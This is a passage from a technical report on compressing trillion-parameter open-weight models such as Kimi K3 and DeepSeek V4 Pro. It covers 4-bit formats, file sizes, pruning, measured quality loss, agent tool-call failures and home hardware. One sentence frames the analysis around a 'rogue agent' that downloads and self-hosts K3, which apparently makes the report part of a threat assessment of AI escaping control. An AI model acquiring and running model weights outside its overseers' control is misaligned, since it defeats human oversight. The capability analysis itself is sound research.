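| NVFP4 | 16 | 8-bit fraction, plus one scale for the whole table | 4.5 |

According to *QATFactory* (2026), which describes software for training models in these formats, a processor can undo MXFP4's scaling just by shifting an exponent. This takes little computation, but the available scales are further apart. In the example, MXFP4 would have to round the scale of 0.05 up to 0.0625, or one sixteenth. The largest parameter would then come back as 0.25 instead of 0.30, and the average error over the block would almost double, from 0.009 to 0.017. NVFP4 can store a scale much closer to 0.05, but it uses an extra quarter of a bit per parameter.

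Some formats also round activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs. This speeds up the arithmetic but barely affects how much memory the weights need. *ReQAT* (2026) identifies unusually large activations as a major source of error in MXFP4, and its method spreads them out by mixing the numbers within each block before rounding. NVFP4 does not need this step because its scales are finer.

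People rarely round every layer to the same number of bits. Moonshot rounded only K3's experts to 4 bits, and people who compress models further also keep some parts at higher precision. The Hugging Face user qtum, who published two very small versions of K3, left the router at 32 bits because errors there send tokens to the wrong experts. qtum also gave the shared experts more bits than the others because the model uses them for every token.

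### Rounding after training and training with rounding

Anyone who has a finished model's weights can round them, usually within hours. The simplest method rounds each number to the nearest allowed value, as in the table above. Better methods are designed to make the rounding errors cancel. GPTQ, a widely used example, rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far, according to *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (2026).

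Another method first runs sample text through the model and records which inputs to each layer are largest, so that the program can take more care in rounding the weights that handle them. qtum's *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports that the recording took about eleven hours for K3 and the rounding took under three. qtum used a sample of 35 per cent code, 30 per cent English and 25 per cent Chinese, and warns that the rounded model will do worse on whatever the sample underrepresents.

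Quantization-aware training builds the rounding into training. At each step, the program rounds the weights, scales them back to their original range, and runs the model with them. It then uses the error in the output to adjust a high-precision copy of the weights. Over many steps, the model settles on weights that still work after rounding. This requires the developer's training data and computing power, so in practice only the developer can do it for a model of this size.

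K3's model card on Hugging Face says that Moonshot used quantization-aware training from supervised fine-tuning onward, with MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations. Supervised fine-tuning is the stage when a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text starts learning from example answers. Moonshot had already released a trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with 4-bit weights in November 2025. *QAT* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, credits quantization-aware training for that model's quality and says the smaller weights doubled its speed.

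Moonshot published K3's expert weights only in rounded form, so anyone who wants a smaller K3 has to round them again. The same is true of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Why a 4-bit version of Kimi K3 saves almost nothing

For years, quantizing a model to 4 bits shrank it by about three quarters if it was published at 16 bits and by about half if it was published at 8 bits. Quantization saves much less space if the developer has already published the model at about 4 bits.

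Quantization saved less space on the newer of two Moonshot models, each with a trillion parameters. Kimi K2, from July 2025, took up 1,090 GB as published and 245 GB in a version averaging roughly 2 bits per parameter, according to *Kimi K2*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* lists that model at 600 GB as published and 240 GB in a similar version. The compressed files are almost the same size, but the saving fell from 78 per cent to 60 per cent because K2.5 was smaller to begin with.

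For K3 and V4 Pro, the average precision of the published weights follows from the size of the download:

Kimi K3: 1,561 GB × 8 ÷ 2,800 billion parameters = about 4.5 bits

DeepSeek V4 Pro: 873 GB × 8 ÷ 1,600 billion parameters = about 4.4 bits

*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF*, 6block's page for its compressed version of the August revision of V4 Pro, gives an average of 4.33 bits per parameter, presumably because of a slightly different parameter count.

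| Model | As published | Average bits | Unsloth's 4-bit version | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 16 | 203 GB (calculated) | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | ~1,490 GB | 16 | 467 GB | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 4.5 | 1,510 GB | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 873 GB | 4.3 | 850 GB | 3% |

Not every developer has made the switch. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes a 254 GB file as 83 per cent smaller than the original, which implies an original of about 1,490 GB, or 16 bits for each of GLM-5.3's 744 billion parameters. This August 2026 model can therefore be compressed much more than K3, which was published a month earlier and has very little room left for compression.

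An ordinary 4-bit conversion can make the newest models larger. 6block calculated that the most common one, Q4_K_M, would turn V4 Pro into a file of about 951 GB, because it averages more than the 4.33 bits per parameter of DeepSeek's release. An 8-bit version would take about 1,670 GB with no gain in quality, because the extra bits can't restore the precision DeepSeek's rounding removed. Despite its label, Unsloth's "Q8" version of K3 averages well under 8 bits per parameter, at 1,560 GB, because it copies Moonshot's 4-bit experts exactly.

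People still mistakenly assume that quantization will bring the usual saving. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user who had written a hardware guide assumed that K3's weights were in 16-bit format and calculated that a 4-bit version, needing 1,540 GB, would run on eight H100s. Another user pointed out that the weights were already at 4 bits and that eight H100s have only 640 GB. The first user then corrected the guide.

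NVIDIA (2026) converted K3's experts from MXFP4 to NVFP4 and most of its attention weights from 16 bits to 8, but the download is still about 1,600 GB. NVFP4's finer scales add about 85 GB to the experts, more than the attention layers save. The conversion adapts the model to NVIDIA's chips but does not save memory. Scores on six benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

### Sizes of the published low-bit files

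Going below 4 bits shrinks these models further. In theory, K3 would take 700 GB at 2 bits per parameter (2,800 billion × 2 ÷ 8). The next step down is often given as 1.58 bits, the information in a parameter that can only be −1, 0 or +1 (log₂ 3 = 1.58). At that precision, K3 would take 553 GB. The published files are all larger than these calculations predict. qtum and 6block give sizes in GiB (1.074 GB), which the table converts to GB.

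| Model | 2 bits in theory | Files labelled 2-bit | 1.58 bits in theory | Smallest file with all experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 700 GB | 711 GB, 861 GB, ~1,009 GB | 553 GB | 580 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 400 GB | 587 GB | 316 GB | 337 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 186 GB | 239 GB, 254 GB | 147 GB | 217 GB |

The gap exists partly because a label such as "2-bit" describes a family of formats, not the actual average number of bits per weight. The 1,009 GB file comes from another uploader's *Kimi K3 GGUF* page, which lists its Q2_K format at 2.9 bits. The extra bits go to scales and to the more sensitive layers.

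The other reason is that the label usually applies only to the experts. K3's size at the lowest precision is easy to reconstruct. Its experts hold 2,723 billion parameters, according to qtum, and the total is about 2,780 billion, according to study notes on Hugging Face. That leaves 57 billion parameters for everything else. The lowest usable format for the experts takes 1.5625 bits per parameter, and Unsloth's smallest file stores most of the rest at about 8.5:

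experts: 2,723 billion × 1.5625 ÷ 8 = 532 GB

everything else: 57 billion × 8.5 ÷ 8 = 61 GB

The sum is 593 GB, and the file Unsloth published is 594 GB. The rest of the model holds only 2 per cent of the parameters but takes up 10 per cent of the file.

qtum tried to save more by cutting that remainder to between 4 and 6 bits. This should have brought the file to about 564 GB, but the program that did the rounding automatically kept ten of the expert layers at higher precision, and the result was 580 GB. It was also slower. On the same machine, qtum's file generated 6.8 tokens a second and Unsloth's 11.5, because the formats in qtum's file take more work to unpack.

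qtum tried lower precision for the experts, using a format that keeps only the sign of each parameter and one shared scale for every 128 parameters. This shrank the file to about 500 GB but made the model unusable. Formats this coarse suit models trained that way from the start, so a good 1-bit or 2-bit version of K3 would probably require more training by Moonshot.

6block built two 2-bit versions of V4 Pro, of about 430 and 480 GB, but withheld both because its 337 GB version predicted text better than either. It therefore has no published version between 372 GB and 587 GB. 6block attributes the poor results to how these 2-bit formats handle V4 Pro's experts, and it saw a similar problem in a smaller DeepSeek model.

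GLM-5.3's smallest file is labelled "1-bit" but averages 2.3 bits per parameter. Unsloth could have made it smaller, since its 1-bit version of GLM-5, which has the same number of parameters, took only 176 GB, according to Unsloth's *GLM-5*. Even so, the 217 GB file is 85 per cent smaller than the original model, while the smallest complete versions of K3 and V4 Pro are about 62 per cent smaller than their originals.

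These savings reduce quality, whereas exact copies of K3's 4-bit weights preserve it. Unsloth's smallest K3 file, for instance, predicts the same next token as the original only about 79 per cent of the time.

### Removing experts that the model rarely uses

A model can also be shrunk by pruning, which removes parameters instead of storing each one in fewer bits as quantization does. In a mixture-of-experts model, the rarely used experts are obvious candidates for pruning. When qtum ran the sample text through K3, the router in layer 40 chose its most-used expert 57,948 times and its least-used expert 52 times.

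qtum scored each expert by the total strength of the signals that passed through it, which depends on how often the router picks the expert and how strongly the expert responds. In every layer, qtum then removed the 64 experts with the lowest scores and kept the other 832. The removed experts had carried about 0.6 per cent of the total signal strength in a typical layer and 2 per cent in the worst. The file shrank from 580 GB to 540 GB, which brings it just under 512 GiB, a common memory size for large workstations. Removing 96 experts would have saved another 17 GB but roughly doubled the lost signal.

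To check quality, qtum measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 1 would mean the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values are worse. qtum tested all the versions on the same Wikipedia passages.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the published weights | 1,561 GB | 1.345 |
| Unsloth's smallest, all 896 experts | 594 GB | 1.882 |
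| qtum's, all 896 experts | 580 GB | 1.919 |
| qtum's, 832 experts | 540 GB | 1.963 |

Removing experts raised perplexity by 0.044, with an uncertainty of 0.068, and qtum concludes that pruning had "no measurable quality cost". That is too strong a conclusion from a test of only about 6,000 tokens, whose result is also compatible with a rise of up to about 0.18, a third of the increase that rounding had already caused. The more serious doubt is about text unlike the sample. An expert that the router rarely chose for code, English and Chinese might matter for Portuguese or chemistry, and a test on English Wikipedia would miss that. Apart from measuring perplexity, qtum only spot-checked Chinese reasoning and code.

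REAP, a method from the chip company Cerebras, also counts how much weight the router gives each expert's answer. qtum left this out because the sample run had not recorded it, and recommends REAP to anyone who needs a stricter criterion.

Pruning could also shrink K3 without further rounding. Removing the same 64 experts per layer from Moonshot's original weights would save about 103 GB. K3 still wouldn't fit on a node of eight B200s, because the weights would fill each GPU's memory completely. Pruning also doesn't make the model much faster, because K3 still uses 16 experts for each token.

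### Quantizing the KV cache

The KV cache can also use lower precision. llama.cpp, the program most people use to run compressed models on their own computers, stores it at 16 bits by default but can go down to about 5. Unsloth recommends this for long texts because about 3.2 times as many tokens (16 ÷ 5) fit in the same memory. NVIDIA's settings for its version of K3 keep the cache at 8 bits.

Quantizing the cache saves the most memory in models with a large cache. With thirty-two users and texts of 64,000 tokens each, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 250 GB less cache at 4 bits than at 8, which is more than its weights take up at 4 bits.

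The newest models have much less to gain from quantizing the cache, because their developers have already made it smaller in other ways. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), most of the model's layers alternate between merging the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one and merging those of every 128. On average, these layers keep about one entry for every 8 tokens, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent text. K3's cache is also small compared with its weights, so shrinking the cache lets a machine serve more agents at once but hardly changes which machines can hold the model.

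## How much quality do quantized models lose?

When a quantized version of Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, many users suspected that it was worse than the original. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), from Red Hat and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta published the weights in BF16, a 16-bit format. The researchers quantized the finished models to three formats. FP8 and INT8 use 8-bit weights and activations, while INT4 uses 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The largest model scored as follows, out of 100.

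| Test of Llama 3.1 405B | 16 bits | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven older academic tests, average | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Six harder academic tests, average | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |
| Chat answers, win rate (Arena-Hard) | 67.4 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 66.5 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| Short programs, stricter checks (HumanEval+) | 80.1 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 78.9 |

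The largest loss at 4 bits was 1.7 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, so the INT4 model solved about three fewer than the original. The FP8 model scored higher than the original in three of the five rows, which gives an idea of how much these scores vary by chance.

Smaller models lost more quality. On the harder academic tests, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 96 per cent of its score at 4 bits, and the 405-billion-parameter model kept 99 per cent. The team also tested models that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step, drawing 20 answers to each question. At 4 bits, the average score of the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 76.2 to 75.0, and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 50.0 to 46.8.

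The choice of rounding method can matter as much as the number of bits. An earlier group reported that an INT8 version of the 405B model scored 10 points below FP8 on the harder academic tests. Kurtić and colleagues tuned the rounding more carefully and cut the gap to 0.7 points. The 8B model scored 67.3 on HumanEval before rounding. At 4 bits, it scored 67.1 with a method called GPTQ and 63.0 with another method.

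Later work has mostly confirmed these results for single answers. In July 2025, the Hugging Face user Fernanda24 posted the largest comparison by someone who neither made the model nor published the quantized file. A 4-bit version of Alibaba's 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder solved 137 of the 225 programming exercises in Aider Polyglot, which covers several languages. The reference score, for a higher-precision version, corresponds to 139. Fernanda24 labelled the reference first as 8-bit and then as 16-bit, so it probably came from someone else's run.

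### Models trained to run at 4 bits

INT4 performed well in the 2024 study, but MXFP4, the format of Kimi K3's experts, does much worse when someone simply rounds a finished model to it. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues in which MXFP8 was nearly lossless but MXFP4 badly degraded the models. They traced most of the damage to MXFP4's power-of-two scales. Multiplying the numbers by three quarters before rounding, to keep the largest ones within the allowed range, recovered much of the lost quality.

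Training with rounding applied is meant to remove the remaining quality loss. *ReQAT* claims full-precision reasoning accuracy for models with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations. One set of layers caused most of the difficulty, and leaving them unrounded greatly reduced the error during training. Mixing the numbers within each block before rounding gave nearly the same improvement while keeping those layers at 4 bits. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* also claims to close the gap to 16-bit training for a mixture-of-experts model.

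Google released Gemma 3 both as 16-bit weights and in versions trained for 4 bits, so their quality can be compared directly. Unsloth tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 67.07 per cent at 4 bits and 67.15 at 16 bits. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 70.64 at 4 bits and 71.5 at 16 bits. However, Unsloth's 4-bit file of the larger model, made by ordinary rounding of the 16-bit weights, scored 71.47, so this test could not show any benefit from the special training.

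Nobody outside Moonshot or DeepSeek can run the same check on K3 or DeepSeek V4, because both companies published the expert weights only at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page describes the 4-bit weights of Moonshot's earlier trillion-parameter model as "lossless", but this is the maker's claim, without a published comparison. The missing comparison matters less to someone who only wants to run the model, because the advertised scores presumably came from the same 4-bit weights that anyone can download. A machine that holds the full download should therefore give the advertised quality.

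Rounding an already quantized model again loses some quality, even if the new format has as many bits. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4* guide compares several files of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, with the official weights. Two files from another publisher store the experts in a different 4-bit format from the original MXFP4. The conversion changes almost every expert weight, by about 5 per cent on average, and the model's most likely next token matches the original's 94 per cent of the time. A file that copies the experts exactly and rounds only the other 4 per cent of the model matches 96 per cent of the time.

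### Below 4 bits

Most publishers of smaller files do not run full benchmarks, which are slow and expensive for models of this size. They measure how far the compressed model's predictions drift from the original's. Besides perplexity and the share of matching top tokens, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole list of probabilities at each position:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

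Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the compressed model's. The divergence is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. Suppose the original gives "Paris" 60 per cent and "Lyon" 40, and the compressed model gives them 80 and 20. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.75) + 0.4 × ln(2), or about 0.10. Both models rank "Paris" first, so a count of matching top tokens would show no change.

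In DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average divergence was about 0.01 with exact copies of the experts, 0.03 with the second 4-bit rounding, and 0.41 with 2-bit experts. The jump below 4 bits also appears in the other measures, and there is little other evidence for the very large models.

| Model | Version | Perplexity, original and compressed | Same top token | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 bits, rounded again | 4.53 and 4.57 | 94% | Unsloth, on another publisher's file |
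| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2-bit experts | 4.53 and 6.08 | 78% | Unsloth, on another publisher's file |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2-bit, 340 GB | 1.84 and 2.41 | not given | Unsloth, on its own file |
| Kimi K3 | 2-bit, 861 GB | not given | about 90% | Unsloth, on its own file |
| Kimi K3 | 1-bit, 594 GB | 1.35 and 1.88 | about 79% | qtum (perplexity) and Unsloth (top token), on Unsloth's file |

Increases in perplexity can be compared between models, but the perplexities themselves cannot, because they depend on the test text. Perplexity rose by 34 per cent for V4 Flash, 31 per cent for K2.6 and 40 per cent for K3. One divided by the perplexity is a kind of average probability that the model gives to the word that came next. For K3, this average fell from 74 to 53 per cent.

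It is hard to say how such a fall affects the model's usefulness. Unsloth's tests of Gemma 3 27B help somewhat, because they use one ordinary benchmark across the whole range of file sizes. The bits per parameter below are calculated from the file sizes.

| File size | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7 GB | about 8 | 71.6 |
| 15.6 GB | about 4.6 | 71.5 |
| 12.8 GB | about 3.8 | 70.9 |
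| 10.0 GB | about 2.9 | 68.7 |
| 7.3 GB | about 2.2 | 59.2 |
| 6.5 GB | about 1.9 | 48.1 |
| 6.1 GB | about 1.8 | 41.9 |

Random guessing would score 25. Gemma lost three points when quantized to 3 bits and another 27 between 3 and 1.8 bits. K3's quality may start to drop sharply at a different bit width, because Gemma is a dense model a hundred times smaller than K3. Larger models may tolerate coarse rounding better, as they did at 4 bits in the 2024 study.

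The compression method also matters more as the files get smaller. Moxin, another publisher of compressed models, made a 138 GB version of DeepSeek V3 that scored at least 78 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. A standard 140 GB file scored 73.0, and a standard 230 GB file scored 77.7. It is easy to read too much into these differences, because Moxin tested its own files and guessing scores 50 on Winogrande.

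### Coding benchmarks at 1 to 3 bits

Almost every benchmark score for a very large model at 3 bits or fewer comes from Unsloth, which publishes the files it tests. In September 2025 its 3-bit version of DeepSeek V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 75.6 per cent on the Aider Polyglot benchmark. Unsloth reported that a 1-bit version, a 192 GB download instead of 671 GB, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 with V3.1's reasoning turned off. The benchmark is independent, but Unsloth published the scores, and a comparison with other companies' models does not show how far each version scored below the original V3.1.

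Newer results cover agent tasks. In November 2026, Unsloth tested a 1-bit version of the October update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It scored 69.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), 65.8 per cent on DeepSWE (software engineering) and 51.5 per cent on AutomationBench. A 1-bit version of Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 68.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 54.0 per cent on DeepSWE.

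These scores show that a 1-bit model can still do agent work, at least on Unsloth's tests. It is harder to judge how much quality the model loses. In DeepSeek's own test, V4.1 Flash's predecessor, V4 Flash, scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at its published precision, 13 points above the 1-bit V4.1 Flash. On DeepSWE, the 1-bit V4.1 Flash scored higher, 65.8 against 54.4, though the benchmark version may differ. If V4.1 Flash improved on V4 Flash as much as DeepSeek's announcements suggest, the 1-bit version probably lost much of that improvement.

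The published evidence for Kimi K3 at 1 bit is even weaker. On Hugging Face, Unsloth gave its 594 GB 1-bit version, the original K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 the same prompt, which asked for an animation of a glass aquarium cracking and bursting. The 1-bit model produced the animation at 36 tokens a second on four B200s. Unsloth says it was not trying to show that its version was better than the other models. A single prompt is almost no evidence of how often the model fails, and the same is true of the earlier success with a 1-bit GLM-5.2 that Unsloth mentions.

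No independent tester seems to have published a benchmark score in 2026 for a model with more than 500 billion parameters quantized to 3 bits or fewer. The closest is qtum's short perplexity test of Unsloth's K3 file. qtum publishes a competing file, so it had no reason to overstate the quality of Unsloth's.

### Failures that an average score misses

In early 2025, Unsloth repeatedly asked its 131 GB version of DeepSeek-R1 to write a simple game, using the same prompt with different random seeds. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* page lists each program's scores on ten criteria, such as whether it drew the pipes and counted the points. The first two programs scored 7 and 7.25 out of 10, but neither ran, in each case because of a few wrong characters. One contained the line "score =!inc", and the other set the score to "B4", a name that was never defined in the program.

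Chat benchmarks are poor at detecting such mistakes because a chat answer can be worded in many acceptable ways. In the 2024 study, answers from the quantized 70B and 405B models shared only about 70 per cent of their words with the original models' answers, but the meaning was nearly the same, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is identical. A program or a tool call has far fewer acceptable versions. A tool call, for example, must give the exact name of an existing tool and put the right values in the right fields.

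Quantization also changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and researchers call both kinds of change flips. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and quantization spoils eight of those answers but fixes eight others, the score is still 70 although sixteen answers have changed. Perplexity has a similar weakness, because the quantized model may give some tokens more probability than the original did, which offsets losses on other tokens.

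Looping is even harder to detect with these measures. In a perplexity or top-token test, the program feeds the model real text and checks its prediction at every position. The model never continues from its own output, so it can't get stuck repeating itself. Unsloth therefore built a test in which the models write their own answers. It has 300 prompts, many of them from agent benchmarks, and compares the first 32 tokens of the compressed model's answer with the original's. For one heavily compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B, top-token agreement was 77 per cent, but agreement over 32 tokens was 8 per cent.

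Unsloth reports that versions of this 27-billion-parameter model below about 3 bits often loop, return empty answers when reasoning is off, and either fail to call tools or keep calling them. It advises against using them as agents, though they can still answer short factual questions. This advice seems inconsistent with the 69.5 per cent Unsloth reports for V4.1 Flash at 1 bit. Both results may be correct, because the newer files use a later compression method and V4.1 Flash is a much larger mixture-of-experts model. But anyone who relied on the top-token figure alone would have judged the Qwen files usable.

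Quantization can also make a model use more tokens. Unsloth says its newest method halves the number of tokens a model uses, compared with other files of the same size. If so, a badly compressed model may need twice as many tokens, and therefore twice as much time, to finish a task on slow hardware.

### Do small losses compound over a long task?

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. If every step has to succeed, and each one succeeds with the same probability regardless of the others, then

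chance of finishing = (success per step)^(number of steps)

The table is an illustration of this formula and contains no measurements.

| Success per step | After 20 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |

If quantization lowered the success rate per step from 99.5 to 99 per cent, an agent would finish a 200-step task about a third as often. An ordinary benchmark would be unlikely to detect the change. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes more than 4,000 trials of each version of the model, but HumanEval has only 164 problems.

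The formula wrongly assumes that errors are independent. At 77 per cent agreement per token, it predicts that about 0.02 per cent of Unsloth's 32-token answers would match the original model's, but Unsloth measured 8 per cent. The disagreements probably cluster in a few difficult places, while long stretches of predictable text match almost perfectly. Some of the gap might also come from measuring the per-token figure on different text.

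The bigger objection is that an agent can notice an error and try again. If a command fails or a program does not run, the agent reads the error message or the report of the faulty line before its next step. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, a 1 per cent error rate leaves an unrepaired error in only 0.1 per cent of steps, and the chance of finishing 200 steps rises from 13 to 82 per cent.

In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents on τ²-bench, where an agent uses tools to solve a simulated customer's problem, either in a shop or at a telephone company. They ran versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 with 9 to 35 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with about 456 conversations per setting. The final scores at 4 bits did not differ significantly from those at 16 bits in any of the ten combinations of model and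 task type. At 8 bits, neither the scores nor the error rates were significantly worse than at 16 bits.

In two of the ten combinations, however, both in the telephone tasks, a larger share of the agents' calls went to tools they did not have when the models were quantized to 4 bits. For Qwen 3.5 27B, the share rose from 0.26 per cent at 16 bits to 1.21 per cent at 4, which is still low. The effect was much larger in Gemma 4 31B, which often tried to use such tools even at 16 bits. Almost all of them were real tools that only the customer could use, such as a switch for airplane mode. Calls of this kind rose from 19.5 per cent of its tool calls at 16 bits to 38.3 per cent at 4.

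| Gemma 4 31B, telephone tasks | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools the agent lacks | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations with five or more failed calls | 51 | 173 |
| Conversations that ended after too many errors | 5 | 46 |
| Recovery rate after a failed call | 55% | 55% |

The 4-bit agent recovered from errors as well as the original did, but it made many more of them. The benchmark ends a conversation only after ten failed calls, which left room for most of the repairs. Jang and colleagues used the recorded conversations to recalculate the scores as if the limit had been lower. The 4-bit agent fell 7.5 points behind the original with a limit of five errors and 16.7 points behind with a limit of two. These gaps are projections, since they did not rerun the benchmark with the lower limits.

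Repairing errors kept the 4-bit agent's final score flat even though it failed two and a half times as often. But an agent can only repair errors when the task allows several attempts. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account or deletes the wrong file can't try again, and Jang and colleagues expect quantization to do more harm in such settings.

The damage was also uneven. The Qwen 3.6 models almost never called a tool they lacked, at any precision. All but three of the 4-bit Gemma agent's 1,646 false calls named a tool that the 16-bit version had also invented. Rounding adds a little noise to the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Jang and colleagues suggest that this noise changes nothing when the right token is far ahead of its closest rival, but can put the rival first when the two are nearly level. If so, quantization would mostly make a model repeat its existing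 mistakes more often. However, one Gemma model with an equally high error rate at 16 bits hardly got worse at 4 bits, so a high original error rate is a warning sign but doesn't predict the size of the damage.

The Gemma agent improved when, after each failed call, it received a list of its tools and a request to diagnose the error. False calls at 4 bits fell from 1,646 to 82, and the final score rose to 71.3 per cent, higher than the 16-bit agent scored without the prompt. Anyone who runs a compressed model can easily add such a prompt.

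Other studies of agents are smaller. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests coding agents that can run their own programs, using two model families at 4 bits and three random seeds. It again finds that final accuracy can hold while the agents use tools differently and fail in different ways. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) made tools fail temporarily and compared how 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models coped, on twenty tasks with five prompts. Which version did better depended on the prompt and the scoring. For Llama 3.1 8B under one prompt, the 4-bit version was 17.5 points ahead when each version was scored only on the tasks it could do without faults, presumably because the 4-bit version's tasks were easier. When both were scored on the same tasks, they were level. When the scoring included tasks that a version could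 not do even without faults, the 8-bit version was 28.3 points ahead. Twenty tasks are too few to conclude much about other models, but the results show how easily a test of this kind can favour either version.

There is little evidence on how quantized models handle long texts. Kurtić and colleagues used RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. At 4 bits, scores fell from 83.3 to 82.2 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 82.8 to 81.1 for the 8-billion one. The team lacked the resources to run the test on the 405B model. Jang and colleagues found that the damage did not grow as conversations got longer. At every stage, the 4-bit Gemma agent made between 1.3 and 2 times as many false calls as the original. Neither study rounded the KV cache, as people with little memory often do, or tested inputs close to the million tokens that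 K3 accepts.

All the models in these agent studies are at least fifteen times smaller than DeepSeek V4 Flash's larger successors and the Kimi models. For those larger models, the best evidence on long tasks comes from their makers. NVIDIA's page repeats the claim that K2 Thinking, which has 4-bit weights, keeps its tool use stable over 200 to 300 consecutive calls. If that is right, training for 4 bits avoids most of the compounding, but the claim comes without a success rate.

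### The same Kimi model on different hosts

Many companies host the same open-weight model, and customers have found that the quality differs. Moonshot built a test for its Kimi models that sends the same requests to each host and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. It scores the decision to call a tool, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* page, with a measure called F1:

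F1 = 2 × calls that both made ÷ (calls by Moonshot + calls by the host)

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* counts the tool calls each service makes and checks whether they have the right format. In its results for K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and its faster Turbo service made 1,984. Fireworks, an independent host, made 1,703, which is 13 per cent fewer than the standard service. All of these calls had the right format, so a check of the format alone would have rated the three services equal.

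Such gaps often have causes other than quantization. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a 2025 attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM with the weights exactly as Moonshot had published them. Out of about 4,000 requests, the model produced 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's service produced 1,286 on the same test. The weights had not been rounded any further, so the fault lay in how the software ran the model.

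Moonshot AI came to a similar view after users kept reporting strange benchmark scores for K2 Thinking. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of them to wrong settings for how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Moonshot started enforcing the right settings on its own service, then compared that service with those of other companies on another benchmark and found widespread differences.

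A rogue agent that downloaded K3 would host the model itself and could make the same mistakes. A wrong setting could reduce the model's quality far more than going from 16 bits to 4 did in any of the tests of large models. Unlike the loss from rounding, these faults can be corrected, often by updating the software.

### Measured loss at each precision

In the table, a test counts as independent if the tester neither made the model nor published the compressed file.

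| Precision | Measured loss | Largest model with an independent test | Independent test above 500B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | Under 1 point with FP8 on Llama 405B; no significant loss for agents of 9–35B | 405B (Kurtić and colleagues) | None found |
| 4 bits, rounded after training | 0 to 2 points on Llama 405B; about 1 point on a 480B coding model; false tool calls up significantly in two of ten tests of small agents (19.5% to 38.3%, and 0.26% to 1.21%) | 480B (Fernanda24), one run | None found |
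| 4 bits, trained for it (Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4) | Makers claim none; outsiders have no 16-bit experts to compare | None | None found |
| About 3 to 4 bits | 0.6 points on MMLU for Gemma 27B; DeepSeek V3.1 scored 75.6% on Aider, loss unknown | None; Unsloth tested its own files | None found |
| About 2 to 3 bits | 3 to 12 points on MMLU for Gemma 27B; perplexity up 31% for Kimi K2.6 | 284B, on another publisher's file (*DeepSeek-V4*), perplexity only | None found |
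| Below 2 bits | 23 to 30 points on MMLU for Gemma 27B; perplexity up 40% for Kimi K3; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 69.5% on Terminal-Bench, loss unknown | 2.8T (qtum), perplexity only | No benchmark found |

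## Can a desktop computer run one of these models?

An ordinary home computer has far too little memory for any of these models, even in their most heavily compressed versions. Some people do run them at home, either on expensive desktop machines or by keeping most of the model outside the GPU. Speeds range from two or three tokens a second to nearly 40.

### Memory in home computers

The best public figures come from Valve's monthly survey of the PCs of its Steam store's users. Gamers usually own better graphics cards than other households, so the survey probably overstates the hardware in an average home. The July figures below come from tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) and the November ones from IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026).

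| GPU memory | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 25.3% | 35.0% |
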